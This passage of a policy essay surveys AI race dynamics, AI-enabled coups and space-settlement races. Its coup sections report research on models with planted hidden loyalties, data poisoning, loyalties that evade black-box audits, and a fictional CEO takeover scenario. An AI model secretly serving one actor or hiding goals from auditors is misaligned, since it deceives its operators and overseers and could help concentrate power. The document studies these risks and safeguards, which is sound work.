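Another weakness of the argument is that it persuades only people who think the danger is large, and a government that trusts its own safety methods may believe the danger is small. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, replies that reliable control of AI removes only one of the risks. A perfectly obedient AGI could still provoke a preventive war, because a rival would fear the government that controlled it.

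### Promising not to use the lead

If one country is going to get far ahead anyway, it could try to convince its rivals that it won't threaten their survival. Patell and Guest call this strategy restraint and examine how the United States might adopt it. They argue that it may be in the United States' own interest to give up some freedom of action to avoid a war, because a war would be extremely damaging to the country even if it won.

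They identify two reasons why such promises are hard to believe. The first, the power-shift problem, is that a promise has to hold after AI has made the country much stronger, when the penalties that restrain it today may no longer matter. Losing a trillion dollars is a serious threat to today's American economy, but might be trivial to one that AI had made many times larger.

The second is the type-shift problem. The leaders who make a promise may be sincere, but voters can replace them, and having great power may change those who stay. Nobody in government has experienced a decisive strategic advantage, so a rival cannot learn much from these leaders' past behavior.

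Suppose an aggressive American government would gain 100 from dominating its rivals and lose 20 from breaking a public promise not to. It would break the promise, for a net gain of 80. The promise is credible only if the government would lose at least 100 by breaking it. American voters may not punish a president for breaking his word to a foreign enemy, and foreign governments would have little power left to punish him.

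Spending money in advance to prove good intentions works even worse. A government that spends 30 on a gesture of peace loses that money whether or not it later attacks. An aggressive government would also spend 30 to keep its rivals from acting until it could gain 100 by attacking, so rivals can't use the gesture to judge its intentions.

Patell and Guest suggest more modest steps that could start soon. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that describe how their models should behave. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and Congress could insist on a say before any first strike. A law to that effect would need careful wording. One failed bill defined a significant conflict as a combat operation by members of the armed forces lasting more than a week. That definition could miss an attack by AI-designed weapons, which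 might involve no soldiers and last only a few hours.

These steps could be enough to change a rival's decision about whether to attack, because a real rival has doubts about whether the United States could and would dominate it. They would not reassure a rival that was sure of both. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States will get it if it is, and a 50 percent chance that the United States will then use it against them. The overall danger is 12.5 percent. If they would attack at anything above 10 percent, lowering the last figure to 30 percent reduces the danger to 7.5 percent and prevents the war. If they were already certain that a decisive advantage was possible and that the United States would get it, the same reassurance would leave the danger at 30 percent, and they would still attack.

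### Chips in escrow and weapons that only defend

The power-shift problem might be easier to solve if breaking a promise automatically brought a very large penalty. In an escrow arrangement, a neutral party holds something valuable and keeps it if the owner breaks the agreement. Money is a poor choice because the United States would eventually want it back, and could wait until the money was returned and then attack.

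Patell and Guest think AI chips would work better. The United States could keep a large share of its chips in a country it doesn't control and use them over the internet for as long as it liked. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

It is hard to decide how many chips the United States should send. Losing a few would not deter a country about to dominate the world, and no American government would agree to send most of its chips. A country strong enough to disarm its rivals could probably also take its chips back by force. The host country could destroy them as soon as it noticed an attack, so the United States would have to seize them at exactly the same time as it attacked. That would be harder, but perhaps not hard enough to deter an attack.

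An active shield is a weapon that works only in defense, because it checks for certain conditions before it fires. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed the idea in 1987. If the United States had only such weapons, its rivals would have no reason to fear a first strike, and it would not need to promise restraint.

Patell and Guest set out three demanding conditions. Rivals have to be confident that the weapons are real active shields and that the United States isn't secretly building other kinds. The shields have to make up a large enough part of the US arsenal, since a country with a thousand defensive drones and a thousand ordinary missiles can still attack with the missiles. And it must be impossible for either side to deceive the shields about whether an attack is happening. Otherwise the owner could fake an attack on itself to unlock them,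 or an enemy could hide a real attack to keep them locked.

A simpler restriction is easier to trust. A weapon that switches itself off outside its own country just has to detect its location, whereas one that fires only in response to aggression has to determine who started a war. Even a location restriction gives little protection against cyberattacks, which have no obvious location, or against a long-range weapon that someone has altered.

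A third mechanism would disable important assets automatically if the United States struck first, for example by cutting the power to its military data centers. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar feature, under which United Nations sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to stop them. But a false alarm could cripple a country that had done nothing wrong, and an enemy would have a strong incentive to cause one. Patell and Guest describe all three mechanisms as speculative and think the United States would be very unlikely to accept them today.

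### Building defenses together, or riding out the transition

In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler suggests that AI will be good enough at detection and monitoring that rivals could deploy defenses that make them all less vulnerable and verify agreements without revealing how their systems work. Both sides might first compete to build offensive weapons, then use AI to switch rapidly to defensive ones.

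This would solve the commitment problem because each side could protect its own share without relying on the other's promises. AI might also make the change so fast that nobody would have long to exploit a temporary gap. Reagan's offer to share missile defenses failed partly because the defenses did not exist yet. Two countries that already had advanced AI would not have that problem.

The early competition in offensive weapons is dangerous because the country that is ahead would have to give up its advantage by agreeing to the switch to defense, and it may prefer to use that advantage first. The switch could also go wrong if one side's factories are faster. For a few months, that side would have both its old offensive weapons and a working defense, the combination that the Soviet Union feared from the United States in 1983. Both countries would therefore have to build at the same pace, and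 each would need a way to verify the other's progress.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), RAND's David Frelinger and Karl Mueller propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy doesn't require an agreement, and it aims neither to win the race nor to slow it down. It would prepare the United States to survive the transition whoever was ahead, which would reduce both a rival's hope of gaining from an attack and America's fear of falling behind.

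Clark quotes an example of resilience from the RAND study of preventive attack. If progress toward AGI depends on enormous computing power, a country could spread the work over many hardened data centers with spare capacity, so that no single attack could stop it. Mazarr recommends similar measures as part of a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. He also recommends formal American and Chinese promises not to attack each other's AI programs, better intelligence, and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind.

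These measures are the most practical of the remedies, because a country can begin them alone and they also help against terrorists and accidents. But they are the opposite of what MAIM requires. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want AI programs to stay vulnerable so that countries are afraid to bid for dominance. The RAND researchers want to discourage attacks by making the programs hard to destroy, which removes the threat that MAIM depends on.

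Hardening also takes years, and others can watch it happen. A Chinese government that saw American data centers moving underground might conclude that its last chance to stop them was passing, as Ehud Barak did when Iran activated Fordow. The United States could say truthfully that it only wanted to protect its AI, but a government planning to dominate its rivals would protect its AI in the same way. Dispersed and hidden data centers are also harder for inspectors to find, which could make an agreement to stop racing much harder to verify.

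The danger of an attack is smaller if both countries harden their programs at about the same rate and start before either is close to a decisive lead. The follower then has little to gain from attacking because it still expects to catch up. If the leader waits until it is months from a breakthrough and then rushes to protect its data centers, it gives its rivals a reason to attack before the protections are in place.

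## Using AI to seize a government before safeguards are in place

Advanced AI could also let a small group within a country seize its government with almost no human supporters. Every ruler so far has needed soldiers to carry weapons, officials to enforce orders and workers to keep the economy running. Any of them can refuse, and a ruler who loses enough of them loses power. If AI could do their jobs, the group would not need their cooperation.

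Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that someone could use AI to seize a government even in an established democracy. Soldiers in mature democracies rarely attempt coups because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. That loyalty would not stop a plotter who did not need soldiers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, who wrote the paper, worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, because these people will be closest to the most powerful systems.

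### Three ways to do without supporters

A leader could openly acquire AI that obeys him personally. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, which gives him a respectable reason to want military AI to follow his orders. Developers might train a system to follow both the law and the commander without specifying which takes priority when they conflict. Davidson and colleagues expect close scrutiny of such choices in normal times, but much less during a war or another emergency. The leader would not have to automate the whole army to stage a coup, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units did not intervene.

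*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) describes models with hidden loyalties, which advance a particular actor's interests without the knowledge of the people who operate, audit or use them. An executive at a leading AI company is in the best position to create such a model. Because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI, the model could pass its loyalty on to its successors. An army that bought one of those successors years later could test it carefully and still miss the loyalty.

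A small group could also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them for political strategy, hacking or weapons development. This would give it an advantage even if no government or army had installed its AI. Companies already use new models internally for months before selling them, and a few executives could end up with access that their employees lack. They could use that access to give other systems hidden loyalties, so the three methods are more dangerous together.

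### Two defenses, one set of machines

AI soldiers and police that never defect would protect whoever commands them. If AI also watched the population closely enough to find opponents before they could organize, a ruler would be very hard to remove by a strike, a revolt or a coup. He could eventually replace even the people who had helped him take power, so he would no longer have to keep them happy.

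The same technology could protect either one person's hold on office or the constitutional procedure for filling it, and both would be forms of defense dominance. In a constitutional order, the people in office change but nobody can take office by force. To protect that order, AI soldiers would refuse unlawful orders, auditors would check them for hidden loyalties, and no single official would control enough of them to stage a coup.

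An AI force that always obeys a ruler and one that refuses unlawful orders can each block the other if deployed first. A legislature can't impose audits on a ruler whose forces will never refuse him. But if the forces already refuse unlawful orders, and several bodies have to approve any change to their training, he can't quietly turn them into a personal guard. Both kinds of force could use identical drones and robots, so an army might install one that always obeys the ruler while believing it had bought one that refuses unlawful orders. Control of the training and later updates therefore matters more than ownership of the hardware.

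A ruler has an advantage in this race because he can give orders, sometimes in secret, while constitutional safeguards require legislators, courts and companies to agree. But far more people would benefit from the safeguards than from a seizure of power. Davidson and colleagues think that even powerful leaders have reason to support them, as long as nobody knows who will be able to seize power.

Powerful people's reason to support safeguards can disappear as one of them pulls ahead. Suppose five people each value sole rule at 3, a secure place in a shared order at 1, and life under another's rule at 0. If each has a 20 percent chance of becoming the ruler, going without safeguards is worth 0.6 to each of them, less than the 1 they get from a shared order, so all five prefer safeguards. Once one of them has more than a one-in-three chance, that person would rather have no safeguards, and the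 others may be too weak to insist on them.

Sharing control among several suppliers reduces the risk of a coup only if the suppliers are independent. Suppose a plotter has a 20 percent chance of corrupting any one supplier's military AI. If the army buys everything from one supplier, the risk is 20 percent. With three suppliers, of which the plotter needs two, it is about 10 percent. But if all three use the same AI model to write their software, the plotter only needs to corrupt that model, and if the chance of doing so is also 20 percent, the risk is 20 percent again. Davidson and colleagues therefore want armies to use several suppliers and those suppliers to use AI from different companies.

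### Too early to succeed, then too late

In the earlier cases, a challenger's chances mostly got worse as the defense approached, but here they improve before they get worse. A plotter who moves too early still needs many people, any of whom can refuse or expose the plot, while one who waits too long has to get past the safeguards.

The table shows an invented example in which each person the plot needs has a 5 percent chance of refusing and exposing it. AI gradually replaces these people while the government installs safeguards.

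| Year | People the plot needs | Chance that nobody refuses | Chance that the safeguards fail | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.6% | 100% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 50 | 8% | 90% | 7% |
| 4 | 20 | 36% | 70% | 25% |
| 6 | 10 | 60% | 40% | 24% |
| 8 | 5 | 77% | 10% | 8% |

If the safeguards arrived two years sooner, the plotter's best chance would fall from 25 percent to 14 percent. Keeping people in their jobs two years longer would have the same effect. The example treats each refusal as independent, but in reality a public refusal may encourage others to refuse, and an arrest may frighten them into complying.

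A coming safeguard can cause a race only if a coup could succeed before the safeguard takes effect. If audits will start in 2028 and no coup could succeed before 2030, a plotter has no chance to act before the audits begin. But if a coup could already succeed in 2027, announcing the audits gives the plotter a deadline. A safeguard that arrives before a coup becomes possible is therefore much safer than the same safeguard arriving a year after. Davidson and colleagues want their safeguards in place by the time AI can first give meaningful help with a coup.

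AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* is a fictional scenario about a CEO who expects the government to tighten its control of his company and feels that his "window to act is closing". He arranges for the company's AI to be given hidden loyalties before he decides whether to use them. The government then creates an oversight committee, but too late. Like the hackers who installed backdoors on thousands of Exchange servers before Microsoft's fix, he can get access with little effort and decide later what to use it for. The scenario's authors give estimates from 2 to 20 percent for the chance that a CEO uses AI to become dictator, assuming that AI itself does not take over.

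Hidden loyalties could become dangerous before any army has robot soldiers. According to Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, secretly tampering with a model's training data could become catastrophic once AI is as good as human experts at AI research. By then AI could be doing nearly all the work of developing new models, leaving few people to notice the tampering.

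Employees who would refuse to build a hidden loyalty into an AI system offer little protection if nobody needs their help, and AI companies are moving toward that point quickly. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that AI did most of a task from a general request while people supervised and approved the result. People at the leading companies still make the major decisions about research and releases, but they review less than 0.01 percent of what AI agents do internally.

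### From ten years in power to forty

A plotter who seizes power might at first have only a weak hold on it. He could still keep it permanently by reaching what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", using each secure period to arrange a longer one. For example, periods of 10, 20 and 40 years would give him 70 years in power, although at the start he could count on only the first 10.

The next table compares three rulers. Each is secure for the first ten years, then has a 10 percent chance of losing power. The first ruler faces the same risk every ten years. For the second, each term is twice as long as the one before, and the risk at the end of each term stays at 10 percent. The third ruler's terms also double in length, but the risk halves each time.

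| Just after year | Ten-year terms, same risk | Doubling terms, same risk | Doubling terms, halving risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 30 | 73% | 81% | 86% |
| 70 | 48% | 73% | 83% |
| 1,270 | Almost 0% | 48% | 81% |

Longer terms help because the ruler faces fewer dangerous moments, but if the risk per term stays constant, he will still lose power eventually. He reaches escape velocity only if the risk keeps falling fast enough. In the last column, the risks add up to 20 percent (10 plus 5 plus 2.5, and so on), so his chance of keeping power indefinitely is about 81 percent.

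A ruler's risk of losing power might fall with each term as technology improves. MacAskill expects advanced AI to help rulers predict threats and avoid mistakes, and he thinks it could lead to treatments that greatly extend life. A ruler who expected to live for centuries would also have more to gain from staying in power. Surveillance that protects a ruler might be popular because it could also stop a terrorist from making a biological weapon. A government could build it for that reason and later use it to stay in office.

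This makes the first ten years very important. Even before a ruler can make his position permanent, it may be too late to remove him. But the example assumes each success makes the next one easier. Dictators have often lost power to their own allies, or ruined their countries with decisions nobody dared question. AI advisers might prevent those mistakes, or they might tell a ruler what he wants to hear.

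A constitutional order could use the same process to protect itself. MacAskill suggests the American founders may have done this unintentionally, because the values they wrote into the Constitution have lasted more than two centuries and could shape the institutions built around advanced AI. A future country could keep a copy of an AI trained to enforce its constitution and use it to check later versions for changes. This would also preserve the constitution's mistakes, so people would need to keep a lawful way to amend the constitution.

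### A company that only its own AI can check

A private company might become the challenger without planning to. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from other people's AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. This protection works while several companies have systems of similar quality, as the leading American companies did when she wrote in June.

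If AI starts to speed up AI research enormously, a company only a few months ahead might have a system that no rival's system could check. Cotra warns that people might then have to rely entirely on Anthropic's Claude to protect themselves from Claude.

She describes two ways this could threaten a government. The company could secretly train its AI to put the company or its CEO first and then sell it to the army and police, in which case that AI would effectively be running the government. Or it could sell nothing and use its AI to develop weapons that would endanger the American military. Both depend on very fast progress, because slower progress would give rivals time to catch up and the government time to respond.

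Keeping several companies about equally advanced would help, but Cotra points out that a tighter race leaves less time to make AI safe. She prefers requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that stop even the CEO from secretly changing this. A third party would have to verify that companies do both.

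The first measure conflicts with the main reason for keeping a model private. Under Cotra's rule, Anthropic would have had to sell Claude Mythos Preview to anyone, including hackers, or stop using it. Davidson and colleagues suggest a compromise in which companies share dangerous capabilities with several trusted groups, such as auditors and the people who protect critical systems. This would prevent exclusive access without giving every hacker the tool, though somebody would still have to choose the groups.

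A reader named Linch replied to Cotra that governments are more likely to nationalize AI companies, wholly or partly. The executive branch might then decide which models to release and what goals they have. Nationalization would remove the danger of a company that is too powerful by transferring its power to people who already command an army.

### Safeguards in December 2026

Audits for hidden loyalties work best when auditors can see how a company made its model. *Conflict of Interest*, by Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. Only teams with access to the model's internal parameters and training data succeeded. A team that could only ask the model questions failed, and most outside auditors have no more access than that. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026)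 gives similar evidence for loyalties that appear only in particular situations.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models with hidden behaviors, including secret geopolitical loyalties, so that researchers can better measure progress in their auditing methods. Kwon and colleagues think the problem is manageable because a hidden loyalty has to favor somebody in particular, which gives auditors something to look for. But they also note that one model already in public use consulted a certain person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

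Detecting an AI model's loyalties also requires testers who want to look for them. Dillingham and colleagues argue that the U.S. government bodies able to test advanced models all belong to the executive branch. Those bodies have good reasons to look for loyalty to a company or a foreign power, but little reason to look for loyalty to the president. The executive branch also awards contracts, controls export licenses and can bring antitrust cases, so a company might favor the president's interests without being ordered to. Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to create its own technical team to test the models that the government uses.

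Contracts are another possible safeguard, but a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has shown how weak they can be. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic's terms banned the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require AI suppliers to allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused in February. In March, Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

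In September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, since it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

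Nothing in the dispute suggests that anyone was planning a coup, and the government had a reasonable objection to Anthropic's terms. An elected government can argue that it, not a private company, should decide how the army uses its tools within the law. A company that could veto military operations would have some of the power that worries Cotra. But "any lawful use" is a poor safeguard in a constitutional crisis, when officials disagree about what is lawful. Davidson and colleagues hoped that contract terms would last because a government cannot change them alone. The Pentagon, however, could instead punish the supplier and buy from somebody else.

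The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* cites the dispute as evidence that the United States has no predictable balance of power between AI companies and the state. Congress had begun to consider such a balance by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None has become law.

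The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before internal use. It would also let the government require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development, which would keep some people in positions where they could refuse. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent organizations for testing. A White House group called the SI Force has given leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, though these audits may not include a search for hidden loyalties.

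Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in December 2026, they would not apply until June 2028. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the leading companies expect AI to develop its successors without people in 2027 or 2028. If the companies are right, the period of risk from hidden loyalties could easily begin before the safeguards apply. The bills would also restrain a company more than a president, because the new regulator would be part of the executive branch.

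### Doubts about the danger and the remedies

Skeptics can point out that armies are cautious about adopting new weapons. A general has little reason to trust a weapon that might misread an order, and Dillingham and colleagues note that current American policy requires a human in the loop when the military uses AI in strikes. If people stayed in command of most of an army's weapons, a plotter would still have to persuade them. Officers could also see that they were about to be replaced and might resist, as Ghana's did when Nkrumah built up his guard. Davidson and colleagues accept that armies will be careful, but expect competition with foreign rivals to make them less so. Slow military adoption would also do little to stop a plotter who used AI to win elections unfairly or to weaken the courts.

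Power is also widely spread today. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that more than two billion people live in electoral democracies and that no company earns even 1 percent of world GDP. A plotter in the United States would face courts, state governments, Congress and rival AI companies. The AI Futures scenario removes much of this opposition by giving one company a commanding lead, but AI Futures agrees that close rivals would make a takeover harder and thinks a sufficiently concerned government could prevent one. These institutions are a strong defense while their AI is about as good as the plotter's, but they would be much weaker if they all depended on the plotter's systems for advice and security.

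Secret political influence may also achieve less than the scenario suggests. A commenter on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* doubted that subtle manipulation by a loyal AI could raise a CEO's odds of becoming dictator more than tenfold, for example from one in a thousand to about one in a hundred. The commenter had low confidence in this guess, and nobody has good evidence about what far more capable AI could do in politics.

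A plotter would also have to trust the AI. A model that seems loyal may be using the plotter to reach goals of its own, and AI Futures Project observes that the two situations would look almost identical from outside. The better AI gets at hiding a loyalty from auditors, the less sure the plotter can be of what else it is hiding. This should deter a careful person, but perhaps not someone who expects to lose power anyway.

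The hardest objection is that a safeguard against AI coups could create risks of its own. A government that fears such a coup might put all advanced AI into one secure national project. Davidson and colleagues concede that this could slow a dangerous race and make the technology harder to steal. But it would also leave the country with a single supplier, and no outsider would have AI good enough to check the project's work. Davidson and colleagues would avoid such a project unless other dangers made it necessary, in which case they would want the legislature and the courts to oversee it.

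Even a modest emergency power raises this problem. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, long before most of the other measures began. For more than a year, one official whom the president can dismiss would control the main new safeguard. A halting order can only stop an AI system, so it is much less dangerous than the power to command one. But an official could use it against one company and spare a friendlier rival, which would move the country closer to a single supplier.

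## Claiming space before others can

Every defense described so far could eventually fail, because somebody might invent a better weapon or find a way around it. In space, part of the defender's advantage would come from distance, which no known technology can shorten. A group that settled another star system first might therefore keep it for as long as it wanted. A race to settle other stars is hypothetical, but governments and companies are already competing for Earth orbits and radio frequencies, under rules that favor whoever files first.

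### Why distance helps a defender

An attacker ten light-years away could fire a huge laser, launch a fast missile or send a fleet. A laser would arrive without warning, since nothing travels faster than light. But the attacker would aim it using an image ten years old, and the beam would take another ten years to arrive. If a space habitat had changed its speed by one meter per second just after that image left, it would be about 630,000 kilometers from its expected position when the beam arrived, farther than the Moon is from the Earth. Lasers are therefore dangerous mainly to things that cannot dodge, such as planets.

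A missile can steer toward a moving target, but the defender gets some warning. A missile launched from ten light-years away at 90 percent of the speed of light would take 11.1 years to arrive, and the defender could see the launch after ten years. That leaves about a year to move valuable equipment or push the missile off course with lasers.

A fleet also has to stop when it arrives. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) is a study of how a civilization could spread between galaxies. According to its calculations, a fusion-powered probe would have to weigh about 14 metric tons at launch, nearly all of it fuel, to stop a 30-gram payload from 80 percent of the speed of light. By the same ratio, 500 tons of weapons would need a fleet of more than 200 million tons, while the defender could build its weapons on the spot.

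Arriving first takes far fewer resources. Armstrong and Sandberg think a 30-gram machine could land on an asteroid, build copies of itself and then build an industry.

Nobody has tested any of this, and the argument is stronger for galaxies than for stars because longer distances give defenders more warning. A missile from the Andromeda galaxy at 90 percent of light speed would give almost 280,000 years' warning, while one from a star ten light-years away at 99 percent would give about five weeks. A tiny machine that can settle an empty star system might also enter an occupied one undetected and build an army in a remote part of it. A settler that has just landed has no lasers or sensors yet, so it would need years of building before it had a strong defense.

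### Finders keepers

If star systems belonged to whoever reached them first, as in MacAskill's example for Forethought, the groups with the most power when settlement began would take nearly everything. An auction would favor whoever was richest when it was held. Owners might later trade or give away some of their stars, but the final division would still depend heavily on who owned them at the start.

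MacAskill thinks this could become possible surprisingly soon after AI begins to speed up technology, partly because launching probes takes little energy compared with the Sun's output. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine machines using material from the planet Mercury to build a Dyson swarm, a vast number of mirrors orbiting the Sun. The table shows how long the swarm would need to collect sunlight to send 30-gram machines to every galaxy within reach.

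| Rocket used for stopping | Speed (share of light speed) | Weight of each probe | Galaxies within reach | Sunlight needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tons | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tons | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours |

These figures allow for large energy losses and, at the highest speed, for 40 probes per galaxy, because dust would destroy many of them. If the machines weighed 500 tons instead of 30 grams, the swarm would need about 940 to 11,400 years. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the energy at less than a minute of the Sun's output, but this is the minimum for sending one 1-kilogram probe to each galaxy.

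Launching the probes would be the easy part. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that automated machines would need 31 years to take Mercury apart. Without a swarm, launching a single 35-ton fission probe would use roughly as much energy as the world now uses in a year and a half. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) accepts that the launches would take fairly little energy, but warns that new discoveries in physics or cosmology could change this dramatically.

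### Could later probes overtake early ones?

The first group to launch might not be the first to arrive. A probe traveling at half the speed of light takes 20 years to reach a star 10 light-years away. A rival's probe at 99 percent of the speed of light takes 10.1 years, so it could launch almost 10 years later and still arrive first. For a galaxy a billion light-years away, the rival could wait almost a billion years (ignoring the expansion of the universe).

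That expansion also puts most distant galaxies out of reach of slow probes. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, probes traveling at 99 percent of light speed can reach about 36 times as many galaxies as probes at 50 percent. A group with slow probes would usually do better to improve them than to launch them, except toward nearby stars where it could arrive early enough to build defenses.

Once probes approach the speed of light, it is nearly impossible for a later one to overtake an earlier one. Light itself would reach a nearby star only five weeks before a probe traveling at 99 percent of its speed. The race would therefore favor whoever first developed very fast probes, so a lead in technology would be more valuable and a hasty launch less attractive.

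### A temporary lead in the solar system

A country or company could start claiming the solar system's resources long before anyone reached another star. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) argues that this could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent material superiority. The Sun gives off over a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives, so whoever captured much of it could outgrow everyone else without fighting. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares this to Russia, which increased its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology, and still benefits from the land.

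Suppose two countries build solar collectors in space, each doubling its total every year, and one starts three years before the other. The leader stays eight times as large. When the two have claimed all the sunlight, the leader has eight-ninths of it, and the other country can no longer catch up by building more. If doubling takes five years, the same head start gives the leader only about 60 percent.

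The leader would still have to hold what it took, and distance would help it much less in the inner solar system. Sunlight reaches Mercury and the Earth within minutes, so an attacker would have nearly current information. Armstrong and Sandberg's mirrors would be mostly film about a thousandth of a millimeter thick, which looks easy to damage. Close to the Earth, attackers may already have the advantage. According to the Space Force Journal, little can protect satellites from a nuclear detonation in orbit without a way to intercept the weapon first.

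A lead in space may also be short-lived. According to New Space Economy's *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain*, a 2023 RAND report found that the advantage of innovating or investing first can fade as adversaries adapt. The claim that a leader would gain permanent superiority is convincing only if it can outgrow its rivals before they attack. Those rivals would have a strong motive to attack early, while the leader's collectors were still few and fragile. Russia expanded east mostly at the expense of peoples with weaker weapons, whereas a company dismantling Mercury might have to contend with several nuclear-armed governments.

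### Would settlers keep promises made on Earth?

A government on Earth would struggle to enforce an agreement ten light-years away, because it would wait 20 years for a reply to any order. An 80,000 Hours podcast episode includes the argument that people will eventually be so dispersed that "you can't coordinate", so they might want to settle some rules for all their descendants beforehand.

The same problem weakens the motive for racing. A government that can't make distant settlers obey a treaty probably can't make them obey its own orders either. It might spend heavily on a settlement that soon ignored it, or even became a rival.

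AI could change this. MacAskill thinks two countries could make a treaty last indefinitely by building it into their military and police AI, if each could verify the other's systems. Probes could also carry AI that followed the treaty. Inspectors would have to check each probe before launch, because they would have little hope of catching it afterward. But a country could use such AI to keep its settlers loyal, which would restore its reason to race.

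### Paper satellites

A much smaller race is already under way around the Earth. Satellites' radio signals can interfere with one another, so governments register planned systems with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. Those who file first generally have priority, and later applicants have to coordinate with them. Filing is far cheaper than launching, which tempts applicants to claim more than they need. The ITU calls systems that exist only in filings "paper satellites", according to Advanced Television's *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU* (2026).

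Launch deadlines are supposed to prevent hoarding. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *China ITU filing to put ~200K satellites in low earth orbit* describes a "use it or lose it" rule that requires an operator to launch its first satellite within seven years of applying and the whole system within 14. Cheng and Ma (2026), in *Satellite industry set for rapid expansion*, add that a filing must pass a technical review and that operators secure their rights only if they launch on schedule.

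In the last week of December 2025, China filed plans for more than 200,000 satellites, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. Two constellations of 96,714 satellites each made up most of the total. Hill points out in *No more room in space?* that the institute behind them had registered in China only on December 30 and had no website. By June, Advanced Television was reporting that China had 244,000 satellites on file and fewer than 2,000 in orbit.

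Grey (2026) argues in *The 200,000-Satellite Filing* that the number of satellites alone shows that China does not plan to deploy them soon. Chinese news outlets partly agree, replying that the filing was lawful but not a final deployment plan (China in Space, *Chinese News Outlets Say Giant Constellation Filing Is Lawful*). China may have filed to keep its options open before other countries' filings limit them, which giving priority by filing date encourages.

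The American company SpaceX soon had permission to launch even more, up to a million satellites that would run AI on solar power. It had defended its request in *Consolidated Opposition re Orbital Data Centers* (2026), and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellite operators' use of radio frequencies, approved it on November 25, 2026. SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033, 10 percent of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026). But Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) notes that the authorization does not specify whether SpaceX must launch all million.

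These deadlines do little to stop hoarding at first. Until November 2035, SpaceX can keep its claim to a million satellites by launching one of them. To meet the later deadlines, it would have to launch about 365 a day for three years to get from 10 percent to half, and about 685 a day for two more years to reach the full million. It has just over 11,000 in orbit today.

Regulators can also adjust the consequences of missing a deadline. Amazon's satellite internet business won approval for 3,236 satellites in 2020 and faced a deployment deadline in July 2026. The FCC (2026) said it wanted to encourage rapid launches, and made its treatment of satellites launched after the deadline depend partly on whether Amazon speeds up production.

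A filing gives much weaker possession than a defended star system would, and satellites wear out and have to be replaced. Still, launching satellites can give a company lasting influence. Marcuzzi and Terzi (2026), in *Outsourcing the final frontier*, found that SpaceX launched close to 80 percent of the mass sent to orbit worldwide in 2025, and that its satellites are taking up orbits and frequencies that later entrants would need. They expect the first companies in space to have the most influence over its rules, much as the East India Companies did in places that European governments could barely control.

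Governments that depend on a national champion may hesitate to restrain it while they compete with a foreign rival. FCC Chairman Brendan Carr said SpaceX's constellation and its competitors would extend America's lead in "Super Intelligence". Astronomers objected that the satellites would interfere with their observations, but the FCC ruled that their objection was outside its jurisdiction.

### Owning the ore but not the mine

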